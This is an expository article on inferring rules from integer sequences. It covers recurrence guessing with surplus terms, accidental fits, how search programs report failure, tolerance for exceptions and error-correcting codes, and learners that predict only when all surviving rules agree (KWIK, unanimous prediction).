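Surplus equations are the main evidence that a fit is real, because each one is another chance for a wrong recurrence to fail. For the Catalan numbers, three equations were enough to fix the four unknowns, since multiplying every coefficient by the same number gives another solution, so the fourth equation was a test. Blümlein and colleagues give an example with 20 terms from a physics calculation, where order 3 and degree 3 lead to 17 equations for 16 unknowns. The system still had a solution, and they put the probability of a coincidence at very roughly 10^−65. The recurrence was correct for every term.

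That probability is so small because the terms were fractions with many digits. A match on a large number is much better evidence than a match on a single digit. Kauers and Koutschan gave an extreme example using the central Delannoy numbers, which follow a recurrence of order 2 and degree 1. They enumerated 4.7 billion combinations of small integer coefficients and starting values, discarding unsuitable ones such as those that produce fractions. Of the remaining sequences, 3,056 had the correct value 321 at position 4, but only one had the correct value 265,729 at position 8, so that term alone was enough to identify the rule within this limited set.

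Many programs hold back some terms to test a candidate. gfun, a package for the algebra system Maple, holds back one nonzero term by default, and the user can raise that number. Wolfram Research's *FindSequenceFunction* uses the earlier terms to find candidate formulas and the later ones to validate them. If the earlier terms leave only one candidate, testing it on the later terms is equivalent to including those terms as surplus equations from the start. Holding terms back therefore adds no information, but it ensures that some terms are left for the test.

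The test also weakens if a program tries many orders, degrees and kinds of formula against the same held-back term. If each wrong formula has a one-in-ten chance of matching a held-back digit, twenty wrong formulas produce two matches on average.

Two more checks apply when the sequence consists of whole numbers. A correct recurrence must go on producing whole numbers, and it usually has short integer coefficients, whereas an accidental one tends to have long coefficients and to run into fractions. The first six digits of π, 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, illustrate both. SymPy's *Sequences* module, part of an algebra library for Python, has a function that looks for a constant-coefficient recurrence of order up to half the number of terms. With six terms this allows order 3, which leaves three equations for three unknowns and nothing to test the answer. The solution is

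4a_n = −89a_{n−1} − 3a_{n−2} + 121a_{n−3}.

It reproduces all six digits and continues with −173.75. The fraction alone disqualifies it as a rule for digits, and the sizes of the coefficients were already a warning.

Some accidental fits pass every such test for a long time. *Automated Proofs (or Disproofs) of Linear Recurrences Satisfied by Pisot Sequences* (Ekhad, Sloane and Zeilberger, 2016) studies sequences in which each term is the square of the previous term divided by the term before that, rounded to the nearest whole number. The sequence that starts 10, 219 follows a recurrence of order 4, with multipliers 22, −3, 18 and −11 from the latest term backwards, up to n = 1402 and breaks it at n = 1403. For the sequence that starts 30, 989, a similar recurrence holds up to n = 15,888. It gives the right terms as long as an error of about 0.275 × 1.0000376^n stays below one half, because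 rounding then removes the error. The error takes thousands of steps to reach one half because 1.0000376 is so close to 1.

A match this long can break only if the true rule lies outside the set. Ekhad, Yang and Zeilberger (2017), in *Automated Proofs of Many Conjectured Recurrences in the OEIS*, point out that for recurrences with constant coefficients, checking enough initial terms proves that two sequences are equal. If the sequences follow such recurrences of orders j and k, their difference follows one of order at most j + k, so if its first j + k terms are zero, the rest are too. The sequence starting 10, 219 agrees with a recurrence of order 4 for 1,403 terms. If it followed any constant-coefficient recurrence of order up to 1,399, the agreement would have continued forever.

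Someone who knows how a sequence is defined can often settle whether a rule holds for every term. Ekhad and colleagues proved conjectured recurrences for 21 OEIS entries, including one whose entry recorded a successful check up to n = 50,000. In *OEIS Open* (2026), a language model proved, at a cost of $3, a recurrence that M. F. Hasler conjectured in 2016 for another OEIS sequence. A predictor that has only the terms can't do this, because a proof has to start from a definition.

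### Searching for short coefficients

Kauers and Koutschan used the preference for short coefficients to search for recurrences in lists that are too short for the standard method. They allow more unknowns than equations, so many recurrences fit, and then use the LLL algorithm to find one with small integer coefficients.

Their example fits a recurrence of order 2 and degree 1, which has six unknowns, to the running totals of the Catalan numbers, 1, 2, 4, 9, 23, 65, 197. Seven terms give five equations, enough to fix the unknowns up to a common factor, but the first six terms give only four. Here are three of the recurrences that fit those six terms.

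| Recurrence | Largest coefficient | Seventh term |
|---|---|---|
| (4n + 6)a_n − (5n + 9)a_{n+1} + (n + 3)a_{n+2} = 0 | 9 | 197 |
| (15n + 2)a_n − (14n − 1)a_{n+1} + (3n − 1)a_{n+2} = 0 | 15 | about 195.4 |
| (18n − 14)a_n − (13n − 29)a_{n+1} + (3n − 11)a_{n+2} = 0 | 29 | 161 |

The method correctly picks the recurrence with the smallest coefficients. Requiring the next term to be a whole number would eliminate the second recurrence but not the third, which gives 161, 214 and −664 before it reaches a fraction.

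Kauers and Koutschan ran both methods on about 6,700 OEIS sequences for which the standard method finds a recurrence. On average, the new method needed 61.2% as many terms as the standard one. This test measures how early the new method finds a recurrence that exists, but a second experiment is more informative about how often it finds one that doesn't. They ran the new method on 545 sequences whose further terms are hard to compute and for which the standard method finds no recurrence. For 37 of these, it found recurrences that gave whole numbers for ten more terms, but in most of these cases they remained sceptical. One recurrence implied that every term from position 30 onwards was 29, which they thought wrong.

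They did believe a recurrence of order 10 for A189281, a sequence that counts certain permutations. The program had found it from 36 terms and could also find it from 29. They then computed four more terms from the definition, and all four matched the recurrence. In their 2023 search of the wider OEIS, the method found recurrences for around 600 sequences, many of them easy to recognise as wrong. They present 22 in detail. They proved eight of these, left nine open, and for the other five proved that some recurrence exists, but not that it is the one they found.

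The search can use the shorter list, but it can't prove that no recurrence exists, because some recurrence always fits when the unknowns outnumber the equations. It prefers simpler fits, and which fits are simpler depends on the notation, as with other measures of simplicity. Kauers and Koutschan tried four ways of writing the polynomials, and each did better than the other three on some sequences. If the program rejects an implausible candidate at one degree, that doesn't immediately show whether the search would fail at the degree above or below.

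### When a search finds nothing

Programs report failure in different ways, and the output rarely distinguishes a proof of absence from an unsuccessful search.

| Program | Output on failure | What may still exist |
|---|---|---|
| gfun, guessrelation | FAIL | a relation beyond the bounds of the search |
| Wolfram Research, FindSequenceFunction | the user's own command, unevaluated | a formula of another kind, or one that the search had no time to reach |
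| SymPy, find_linear_recurrence | an empty list | a recurrence of higher order |

In an example from SymPy's manual, the function that searches for linear recurrences returns an empty list when given ten terms of the squares and a maximum order of 2. Without the maximum, it finds a_n = 3a_{n−1} − 3a_{n−2} + a_{n−3}. The empty list is correct, because no recurrence of order 2 or lower fits the terms, but it doesn't show that the squares follow no linear recurrence at all.

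One gfun command looks for a differential equation satisfied by the power series whose coefficients are the given terms, and the wording about failure in its manual is now more careful. The older version searched by default up to order 2 and degree 3, and according to its manual, failure on a long enough list proved that no equation within those limits existed. Version 5.0, from August 2026, sets no default maximum order or degree. According to the new manual, failure means only that gfun found no equation within the bounds on order, degree, coefficient size and validation. Under the new defaults, the old wording would imply that no such equation exists at all, which a finite list cannot establish.

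By default, FindSequenceFunction spends at most ten seconds searching any one family of functions or carrying out any one transformation. If it returns the command unevaluated, the user can't tell from that whether it finished a search or ran out of time. More time would help only if the search was unfinished.

A program can avoid confusion by reporting which part of the search it completed. For 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, it could report that no constant-coefficient recurrence of order 4 or less fits. If time ran out after order 2, it would still have proved that no recurrence of order 1 or 2 fits, and it could add that it had not tried orders 3 and 4.

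## What to do when no rule in the set fits

If a completed search finds no rule that fits, there are at least four possible explanations. Someone may have miscopied or mismeasured a term. The sequence may have switched rules partway through. It may follow a single rule that isn't in the set. Or it may have no rule shorter than the list itself, as with rolls of a die.

The first term that breaks the rules isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Given 1, 4, 9, 16, 26, a program limited to quadratics can report only that no quadratic fits. Later terms are more informative.

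| Explanation | What later terms do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted term | return to the old rule | 1, 4, 9, 16, 26, 36, 49 |
| Change of rule | follow a new rule | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12 |
| Rule outside the set | keep breaking the rules in the set, often in a pattern | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 30, 57, 88, 163, 230 |
| No short rule | keep breaking the rules, even in a larger set | 2, 6, 6, 1, 3, 5, 2 |

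A few later terms can still mislead. The region counts for evenly spaced points, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 30, 57, match the ordinary circle count R(n) except in the sixth term, so the 30 looks like a miscopied 31. But the eighth term is 88, not the 99 that R(n) gives. Three chords can meet at one spot inside the circle only if the number of evenly spaced points is even, so the two counts differ at every even number from 6 onward.

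Checking the source can be quicker than waiting for more terms. For example, recounting the regions for six evenly spaced points gives 30 again, which rules out a copying error.

A program can only report which rule sets have failed, because it cannot establish from a finite list that a sequence has no short rule. The digits of π look random if the program has no procedure for computing them, and no program can find the shortest description of every list.

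### What it costs to allow exceptions

No quadratic fits all of 1, 4, 9, 16, 26, 36, 49, but n² fits every term except the fifth. Those six terms are three more than are needed to determine a quadratic. The differences also help to locate the error. The third differences of a quadratic are all 0, but here they are 0, 1, −3, 3. An error of 1 in a single term produces the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1, and this sequence is one term too short to show the final −1.

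A program that allows exceptions needs more terms before it can rule out every rule in its set. This is the case, for example, when the rules are polynomials of degree at most d and the program allows at most e exceptions among N terms.

1. Some polynomial in the set fits any d + 1 terms. If at most e terms remain, they can all be exceptions, so every list fits. The program can therefore refuse a list only if N ≥ d + 2 + e.
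2. Suppose two different polynomials each miss at most e terms. Then both match at least N − 2e of them. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d places, so this is impossible if N − 2e is d + 1 or more. The rule is therefore guaranteed to be unique if N ≥ d + 1 + 2e.

For quadratics, the numbers are as follows.

| Exceptions allowed | Terms needed before refusal is possible | Terms that guarantee a unique rule |
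|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 |

If a rule is allowed two exceptions, two different rules can fit the same six terms. For 1, 4, 9, 16, 37, 56, the rule n² misses the last two terms, and 2n² − 3n + 2 misses 9 and 16. The first rule gives 49 as the next term, and the second gives 79. The seven-term sequence ending in 49 is long enough that no quadratic other than n² matches five of its terms.

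The next term may itself be an exception. If the program allows two exceptions and has found only one, n² still fits the list whatever the eighth term is. The program can therefore report 64 as the eighth value of n², but not as the next term in the list.

The number of terms needed also depends on the kind of rule. *Sparse Polynomial Interpolation Codes and their decoding beyond half the minimal distance* (Kaltofen and Pernet, 2014) deals with sequences that follow constant-coefficient linear recurrences. If the order is at most T and up to e exceptions are allowed, its guarantee of a unique rule requires 2T(2e + 1) terms, so each extra exception adds 4T terms, compared with two for a polynomial. With one exception allowed, guaranteeing a unique rule for the circle count takes seven terms if the rule is a polynomial of degree 4 and 30 if it is a recurrence of order 5.

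Recurrences require more terms because two of them can agree almost everywhere. Take 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, repeated forever, and a second sequence that changes the sign of every other 1. Both follow recurrences of order 5, yet they differ in only one term out of ten. To find a recurrence of order at most T despite up to e errors, Kaltofen and Pernet's method cuts the list into 2e + 1 blocks of 2T terms and finds a recurrence for each. At most e blocks contain an error, so most blocks give the correct recurrence. A user who will accept several candidates needs only e + 1 blocks, because at least one of them will be free of errors. For order 5 and up to ten errors, this takes 110 terms, which Kaltofen and Pernet reduce to 74 by also trying evenly spaced terms, such as every second or third one.

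### How error-correcting codes fail

Engineers use the same arithmetic to protect messages from noise. Reed and Solomon (1960) introduced one such scheme in *Polynomial Codes Over Certain Finite Fields*. The m symbols of a message are the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most m − 1. The sender transmits the polynomial's values at more than m points, using a finite number system so that each value takes a fixed number of bits. Any m of the received values determine a polynomial. Without errors, every choice of m values gives the same polynomial. With errors, different choices can give different ones, and the receiver takes the polynomial that occurs most often.

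The same vote works for the seven terms 1, 4, 9, 16, 26, 36, 49. Of the 35 ways to choose three terms, the 20 that leave out the 26 all give n², and the other 15 each give a different quadratic, so n² wins by 20 votes to 1. In general, a wrong polynomial can match all e errors but at most d correct values, while the right one matches all N − e correct values. The right one is therefore certain to win if N − e > e + d, which is the same as the uniqueness condition.

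Later decoders instead look for a *codeword* (a list of values the sender could have transmitted) that differs from the received list in at most t places. If there is none, they report failure. In *On the Decoder Error Probability for Reed-Solomon Codes*, McEliece and Swanson (1985) analyse the code on NASA's Voyager spacecraft, which sends 255 symbols for every 223 symbols of message. It corrects up to 16 errors, the most the uniqueness condition allows, since 223 + 2 × 16 = 255.

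A reported failure means that at least 17 symbols are wrong. A reported success is less certain, because a message with 17 or more errors may lie within 16 symbols of the wrong codeword. The decoder then returns the wrong message without any sign of the error. For example, suppose someone sends the first seven squares and noise changes the last three to 37, 56 and 79. A decoder that allows two errors finds 2n² − 3n + 2, which misses only 9 and 16, and wrongly changes those two to 11 and 22.

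Wrong corrections hardly ever happen on Voyager. Even when a message has more than 16 errors, McEliece and Swanson put the chance of one below 3 in 10^14, because only a tiny fraction of all possible lists lie within 16 errors of a codeword. Short lists of small numbers offer much less protection. Allowing one exception raises the number of five-digit lists that straight lines fit from 26 to 1,356, or about one in 74. McEliece and Swanson also assume that all patterns with the same number of errors are equally likely. This assumption fails badly for the evenly spaced circle count, because its departures from R(n) always come at even positions.

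### Exceptions in early LISP programs

Programmers met these problems in the early 1960s. *The Programming Language LISP* (1964), by Abrahams, Berkeley and colleagues, includes a chapter by Edward Fredkin on finding patterns in data. One of Fredkin's functions takes repeated differences until they are all equal, then uses them to extend the sequence. Given the whole numbers from 1 to 12 with 38 in place of 8, it predicts 23,773 as the next term. Extending the polynomial through N terms by one term multiplies an error in term k by C(N, k−1), apart from the sign. Here the error of 30 is multiplied by C(12,7) = 792, which adds 23,760 to the correct value of 13.

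Fredkin wanted a program to describe this list as the whole numbers with one exception, and to recognise a change of rule in a list of the whole numbers up to 6 followed by even numbers. He proposed encoding each list in many ways and keeping the shortest encoding.

In the next chapter, Malcolm Pivar and Mark Finkelstein describe a program called OUTFCN, which turns a list into a short LISP program that generates it. Given the squares with 26 in place of 25, it produces the rule "26 if n = 5, otherwise n²". If neither a simple polynomial nor one with a few exceptions fits, the only encoding OUTFCN offers is the list itself. The programmer sets how much shorter than the list an encoding must be.

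The program NEXT also looks for a pattern in the exceptions to a rule. One example has 34 terms, all 0 except for the numbers 1 to 6 at positions 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and 27. NEXT starts with the rule that every term is 0, then lists the positions and values of the exceptions and applies itself to both lists. The gaps between positions are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so it predicts another exception at position 35, with the value 7. If the values had been irregular, NEXT would have returned "no pattern found". But if it had found no pattern in the positions, it would have predicted 0, which is hard to justify when exceptions keep appearing at unpredictable places.

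The same idea applies to the evenly spaced circle count. After ten terms, the exceptions to R(n) are at 6, 8 and 10, so the next should come at 12. A program could predict 386 for the eleventh term, which is correct, and decline to predict the twelfth, because the values at the exceptions (30, 88 and 230) show no obvious pattern.

### Charging for exceptions

Pivar and Finkelstein relate their measure to a suggestion by R. J. Solomonoff, that the worth of an encoding depends on the number of bits in a program that uses it to generate the sequence. A cruder version counts numbers instead of bits. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and each exception takes two more numbers, its position and its value. The encoding is therefore shorter than the list only if

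N > d + 1 + 2e,

which is one term more than uniqueness requires.

That extra term matters. The squares with one exception take five numbers instead of seven. The list 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 30, 57 takes seven numbers whether listed directly or encoded as R(n) with one exception, since R(n) has degree 4. A program that relied on uniqueness alone would change the correct 30 to 31 and predict 99 for the eighth term, which is really 88. If it then allowed a second exception, the ninth term, 163, would satisfy the uniqueness condition again, and the program would predict 256 instead of 230. This could continue indefinitely, with a new exception at every even position, but the encoding would never be shorter than the list.

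Bits are a better measure than a count of numbers, because small numbers take fewer bits, but the total still depends on the notation.

Penalties can also separate isolated errors from a change of rule. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) discusses readings from a probe as it descends a borehole. The readings jump when the probe enters a new layer of rock, but they also drop briefly when it malfunctions, and most existing methods can't distinguish the two. The paper's method adds a fixed penalty β for each new segment and a penalty of at most K for each reading that fits its segment badly. Merging a segment of m readings into its neighbour removes a penalty of β and adds at most mK, so the method never keeps a segment shorter than β/K.

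The same penalties work for exact rules. A straight line fits any two terms, so a program that looks for changes from one line to another should set β above 2K, which forces every segment to contain at least three terms. This also means the program detects real changes later. After 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, it treats the last two terms as exceptions and predicts 9. If the next term is 12 and β is below 3K, a change of rule carries a smaller penalty than three exceptions, so the program switches to the new line and predicts 14.

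### Enlarging the set, approximating or staying silent

If the true rule may lie outside the set, the natural response is to enlarge the set and gather more terms. But enlarging the set until some rule fits doesn't test whether that rule is right. For 1, 4, 9, 16, 26, 36, 49, no polynomial of degree 3, 4 or 5 fits, but one of degree 6 does, and it gives 99 as the next term. Its fit is not evidence for it, because some polynomial of degree 6 or less fits any seven terms.

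Another response is to accept the nearest rule in the set, which need not be the one with the fewest mismatches. Mukouchi (1993), in *Inductive Inference of an Approximate Concept from Positive Data*, considers learners that see only members of an unknown set. They approximate it with a *minimal concept*, a set in the hypothesis class that contains the whole target, with no smaller set in the class that also does. For example, if the target is the squares of the even numbers (4, 16, 36, 64, ...) and the class consists of the sets of multiples of each positive integer, the minimal concept is the multiples of 4. This set contains all the target squares, but also other numbers such as 8 and 12. A sequence predictor could use it to narrow down the next term, but could not determine the term exactly.

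Some targets have no minimal concept. For example, if every set in the class is finite, none contains an infinite target. Mukouchi therefore also studies machines that settle on a minimal concept if there is one and otherwise refute the class.

The argument for declining to predict is that an approximate rule can't be trusted to give an exact term. For the evenly spaced circle count, R(n) is the natural approximation, but it is wrong at every even position after the fifth term. A program that changes a term in the list to fit R(n) and then prints 99 without disclosing the change misleads its user.

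The argument for giving a labelled approximation is that the user may have to act anyway, and a near fit is useful evidence. Mukouchi observes that people often want an approximate answer even when no rule in the class fits exactly. A user told that "no quadratic fits, but n² fits every term except the fifth and would give 64 next" can check the fifth term, and the statement is true whatever caused the mismatch. Likewise, a user who knows that the points on the circle are evenly spaced can reject R(n) once told that it misses the sixth term.

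A label is useful only if it stays with the number, and it may be lost when another program reads the output or someone copies the 64 into a spreadsheet. A safer design returns ⊥ as the next term and reports the near fit separately, so that software that requires an exact term doesn't receive a conditional one.

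## Predicting only when all surviving rules agree

A system follows the *unanimity rule* if it predicts a next term only when all its surviving rules give the same one, and otherwise returns ⊥. Such a system never predicts a wrong term in what learning theorists call the *realizable case*, where the true rule belongs to the rule set. The true rule fits every term, so it always survives, and any term that all the survivors give must be correct.

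Khani, Rinard and Liang point out in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016) that no other system with this guarantee can answer more often. If two surviving rules give different terms, either rule could be the true one, so any answer might be wrong.

### The enumeration algorithm

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) developed a theory of learners that must either answer correctly or output "I don't know". They called these KWIK learners, after the paper's title. They were mainly interested in programs that learn by exploring, which need to distinguish what they have already learned from what they still have to try.

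An opponent picks the true rule from the rule set, then asks a KWIK learner any questions it likes, in any order. The learner replies to each with an answer or with ⊥ ("I don't know"), and it sees the correct answer only after a ⊥. Every answer must be within ε of the correct one, and the chance that a run breaks this requirement must be at most δ. The number of ⊥s must also stay within a limit, since otherwise a learner could succeed by never answering. For sequences without errors, each question is a position n, the answer is the nth term, and ε and δ can be zero.

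For a finite rule set H, Li and colleagues give a simple method, the enumeration algorithm:

1. Begin with every rule in H as a survivor.
2. For the next position, work out the term that each survivor gives, and collect the different values.
3. If there are no values, no rule has survived, so the true rule is not in H.
4. If there is exactly one value, return it.
5. If there are two or more, return ⊥, wait for the actual term, and delete every survivor that gave something else.

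Steps 2 to 5 repeat for each new position. If H contains |H| rules, the algorithm returns ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times. It returns ⊥ only when at least two surviving rules predict different terms, and the actual term can't match both, so each ⊥ removes at least one rule. After |H| − 1 removals, at most one rule is left, so no further disagreement is possible.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. With ten patrons there are 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the algorithm returns ⊥ at most 89 times. A learner that only memorized outcomes might return ⊥ once for each of the 1,024 possible groups. Memorizing would not help predict a sequence, because every position is new.

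Li and colleagues want the limit on ⊥s to hold even if the true rule is missing, although the answers may then be wrong. A system that keeps outputting ⊥ after all its rules have failed will eventually exceed any limit. It can avoid this by reporting "no rule fits" as a separate output, but then |H| − 1 limits only the ⊥s caused by disagreement between rules.

### A run with five rules

Suppose a system has five rules. The first is doubling, and the second is the circle count. The third adds the previous five terms, with 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 placed before the first term, and gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, 61 (OEIS, *Pentanacci numbers*). The fourth and fifth count the most pieces you can get from a cake and a pancake with straight cuts, starting from no cuts. The cake sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 8, 15 (OEIS, *Cake numbers*), and the pancake sequence, known as the "lazy caterer" numbers, begins 1, 2, 4,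 7 (OEIS, *Central polygonal numbers*).

If the circle count is the true rule, the run goes as follows.

| Position | What the survivors give | Output | Actual term | Rule deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | all five give 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | none |
| 4 | lazy caterer 7, the others 8 | ⊥ | 8 | lazy caterer |
| 5 | cake 15, the others 16 | ⊥ | 16 | cake |
| 6 | doubling 32, the others 31 | ⊥ | 31 | doubling |
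| 7 | sum of five 61, circle count 57 | ⊥ | 57 | sum of five |
| 8 | circle count 99 | 99 | 99 | none |

The system makes no prediction four times, which is the limit for five rules. The rules drop out one at a time because most of them are closely related. The lazy caterer, cake and circle numbers are the sums of the first three, four and five entries in a row of Pascal's triangle, while doubling sums the whole row. Each therefore matches doubling for one more term than the one before it.

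The system would have output ⊥ fewer times if a different rule had been true. If the lazy caterer rule is true, it outputs ⊥ only once, because the fourth term, 7, eliminates the other four rules. The number of ⊥ outputs also depends on the order of the questions. The five rules give 64, 57, 61, 42 and 22 for the seventh term, so someone who could look up that term first would identify the rule after one ⊥. The limit of |H| − 1 holds for any order.

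### Answering before the rule is known

The system named the first three terms correctly while all five rules were still alive. Li and colleagues show that this can happen even with infinitely many survivors. In their example, a program has to find the cheapest of three paths through a network. Each step on a path has a list of three numbers, and its cost is

w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + w_3·x_3,

where the program can see the x's but not the weights w. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0.

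The program first takes the middle path, which has the fewest steps. It finds that a step with the numbers (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and that one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. So w_1 = 1 and w_2 + w_3 = 2, which leaves infinitely many possible weights. They all agree about a step on the bottom path with the numbers (0, 1, 1), because subtracting the second observation from the first gives its cost:

3 − 1 = 2.

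The bottom path's only other new step has the numbers (0, 0, 0) and costs nothing. The program therefore knows that the bottom path costs 14, against 13 for the middle one. (The paper at first gives 15 for the bottom path, but its own calculation gives 14.)

The top path contains steps with the numbers (0, 0, 1), whose cost is w_3. The observations don't restrict w_3, so the program returns ⊥ for these steps, which is a reason to try them. It then finds that their cost is 0 and that the top path has the lowest total cost, 12.

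A program that picked a single set of weights to fit its observations could easily pick 1, 1 and 1. These weights fit every observation but give the top path a total of 14. The program would then always take the middle path, and because that path's total is exactly the predicted 13, it would never discover its mistake about the top path.

The limit of |H| − 1 doesn't help when the set is infinite, but the structure of the set may give a finite limit. In this example, each ⊥ leads to an observation that the earlier ones did not determine, and with three weights there can be at most three such observations. Li and colleagues find the same limit when the task is to give the distance from any point in a plane to a hidden point. The first distance puts the hidden point on a circle, and a second usually leaves two candidates, where the two circles cross. The learner can already answer for any point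 on the line through the two places it has measured from, because every point on that line is equally far from both candidates. A third measurement, taken from off the line, identifies the hidden point.

Learners for different families of rules can also be combined into a system that answers only if every learner has an answer and the answers match. Li and colleagues pair a learner for straight lines with one for distances from an unknown point on a line. After the system observes that input 2 gives 2 and input 8 gives 4, each learner has exactly one rule left, (x + 4)/3 for the line and |x − 4| for the distance. For input 1, these rules give 5/3 and 3, so the system returns ⊥. It then receives the correct answer, 3, and rules out straight lines. A program that stopped at the first family with a unique fit could have returned 5/3.

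### Reliable learning, from tax rules to geography questions

The idea is older than the KWIK framework. Thomas Mitchell described version spaces, or sets of surviving rules, in 1977. Rivest and Sloan used them to build a learner in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988). They call a learner *reliable* if the program it produces is always correct when it answers "yes" or "no" to whether something falls under the concept. The program may also answer "I don't know". A program that always did so would be reliable, so they add a second requirement. With high probability, the program must answer "I don't know" for only a small fraction of cases drawn from the same source as the training examples.

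One example is a simplified American tax rule for who counts as a taxpayer's dependent. The whole rule may be too complicated to learn at once, so a teacher breaks it into pieces, such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college". For each piece, the learner keeps every simple formula that fits the examples. If all the formulas for a piece give the same answer for a person, that answer must be correct, and the learner can use it in later lessons. If the answers differ, the learner sets that example aside. The finished program can trace an "I don't know" to the piece that caused it, so the teacher knows which lesson needs more examples.

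Rivest and Sloan measure the share of randomly drawn cases on which the learner declines to predict. The KWIK framework instead counts the times the learner declines, and an opponent can choose the questions. Counting suits sequences better because their terms arrive in a fixed order, not at random.

Khani and colleagues applied the unanimity rule to semantic parsing, the translation of a question such as "area of Ohio" into symbols that a database can process. Their training examples pair whole questions with sets of symbols, without marking which word produces which symbol. A rule here is a table that lists the symbols each word contributes. Suppose the parser has seen "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa". It can get the symbols for "area of Ohio" by adding those for the first and third questions and subtracting those for the second. Every table that fits the examples must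 give this result, even if the tables disagree about what "of" contributes.

The parser can't test all the tables, because there may be infinitely many. Khani and colleagues therefore allow fractional entries, choose one fitting table and pick a second at random from those around it. If the two give the same output for a question, then with probability 1 all the fitting tables do. This is because, when the fitting tables disagree, those that match the first table's output form a thin slice of the set, like a plane within a solid, and a random choice has zero probability of landing on it. Allowing fractions adds more fitting tables, which may make the parser decline to answer more often but never makes it answer wrongly.

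The same check works for linear recurrences. When a recurrence uses the previous five terms and fits 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, its next term is 62 − c_1, where c_1 multiplies the latest term. Two solutions chosen at random will almost certainly differ in c_1 and so predict different next terms, but two chosen by hand may have the same c_1 and hide the disagreement. For example, the multipliers 5, −10, 10, −5, 1 and 5, −10, 10, 0, −9 both fit, and both give 57.

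Khani and colleagues tested the parser on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about United States geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. It produced the full query for 59% of the test questions and got none of them wrong. The best parser at the time reached 91.1% on both precision (the share of its answers that were right) and recall (the share of all questions it answered correctly). The unanimous parser therefore avoided an error rate of about one in eleven, but left about four in ten questions unanswered. This comparison is rough because the other parsers relied on more hand-designed features.

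The proof of perfect precision doesn't cover this result, because real questions break the assumption that each word always contributes the same symbols. Khani and colleagues reduced the problem by using pairs of neighbouring words and by discarding training examples that the best-fitting table got wrong. Making no errors in about 165 answers is encouraging, but would not be surprising even with a true error rate of 1 or 2%. Khani and colleagues suggest using the parser to certify some of another system's answers, or as a first pass that leaves the remaining questions to people.

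They also tried choosing the training examples, asking a person only for answers that the examples so far did not determine. This halved the number of examples the parser needed for the same recall. Semantic parsing has since moved largely to neural networks, for which an exact check of every setting that fits the training data is impractical.

### When the true rule is missing

The guarantee does not cover sequences whose rule is outside the set. For example, the rule R(n) + C(n−1,7) matches the run above through the seventh term but gives 100 instead of 99 at the eighth, because C(n−1,7) is 0 up to the seventh term and 1 at the eighth. The system declines to predict the same four times, is left with only the circle count, and predicts 99. A user cannot tell this output from the correct 99 in the original run.

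Several surviving rules can also agree on a wrong answer. If the points on the circle are evenly spaced, the sixth term is 30. The five-rule system makes no prediction for that term, because doubling gives 32 while the circle count and the sum of five give 31. All three rules are wrong. If the designer had left out doubling, the two remaining survivors would have agreed, and the system would have wrongly predicted 31. Including doubling prevented that error even though doubling was also wrong. Agreement among a few similar rules is therefore weak evidence that the set contains the true one.

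A predictor that sees every term can make only one such error in a sequence. All the surviving rules gave the same wrong term, so the actual term eliminates them all, and after that the system reports that no rule fits. A KWIK learner lacks this protection because it sees the correct answer only after it outputs ⊥. A program that must supply several terms at once also lacks it. For example, if the sequence has 100 in eighth place, the circle count gives 99, 163, 256, but the correct terms are 100, 171, 292.

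An error in the data can have the same effect when the true rule is in the set. If someone copies the seventh term as 61 instead of 57, the system deletes the circle count, keeps the sum of five and predicts 120. Khani and colleagues deal with errors in training data by keeping every rule that misses at most a fixed number of symbols. With one miss allowed, the system keeps both rules despite the false 61 and returns ⊥ because they predict 99 and 120. On the correct list, the allowance makes the system return ⊥ once more and resume answering at the ninth term instead of the eighth, because a rule now has to miss twice before the system deletes it.

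Li and colleagues left open how to adapt their framework to cases where the correct rule is missing from the set. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, addressed this by allowing the best rule in the set to be slightly wrong. They found that learning can then be substantially slower, even for simple problems. Their approach suits tasks where a nearly correct answer is good enough, such as estimating the cost of a path, but not predicting a sequence of whole numbers, where a term that is off by 1 is wrong.

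### When a far-fetched rule forces silence

A larger set of rules is less likely to omit the right one, but under the unanimity rule a single surviving rule can prevent a prediction, however implausible that rule is. If we add "the circle count, but with 1 added to the eighth term" to the five rules, two rules survive after 57. One predicts 99 for the eighth term and the other predicts 100, so the system must decline to predict instead of answering 99.

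One such rule makes the system decline to predict once. Suppose instead that the system has a hundred of them, with the extra 1 at the eighth term, the ninth, and so on up to the 107th. If the plain circle count is true, each of these terms eliminates only one of the hundred rules. The system declines 104 times in all, again exactly the limit for its 105 rules, and doesn't predict another term until the 108th. If it had a rule of this kind for every later position, it would never predict again.

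One reply is to discard implausible rules, such as any rule that needs an exception clause. This restores the answer 99, but the guarantee then covers fewer sequences. If the eighth term is actually 100, the system with fewer rules gives a wrong answer where the larger one would have made no prediction. People may also misjudge which rules are implausible. Someone who has seen only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 might well discard the circle count and the sum of five, and predict 32.

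It is safer to discard rules before any terms arrive. The designer can then tell users which rules the system considers, and the guarantee holds for exactly those. If the system instead drops a rule that still fits because it prevents a prediction, it removes the disagreement that should have made it decline, and it can justify almost any prediction this way.

Another reply is to accept a large majority. Suppose the five-rule system predicts a term whenever at least three quarters of the surviving rules give it.

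| True rule | Unanimity: silences | Unanimity: wrong terms | Three quarters: silences | Three quarters: wrong terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy caterer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cake | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubling | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
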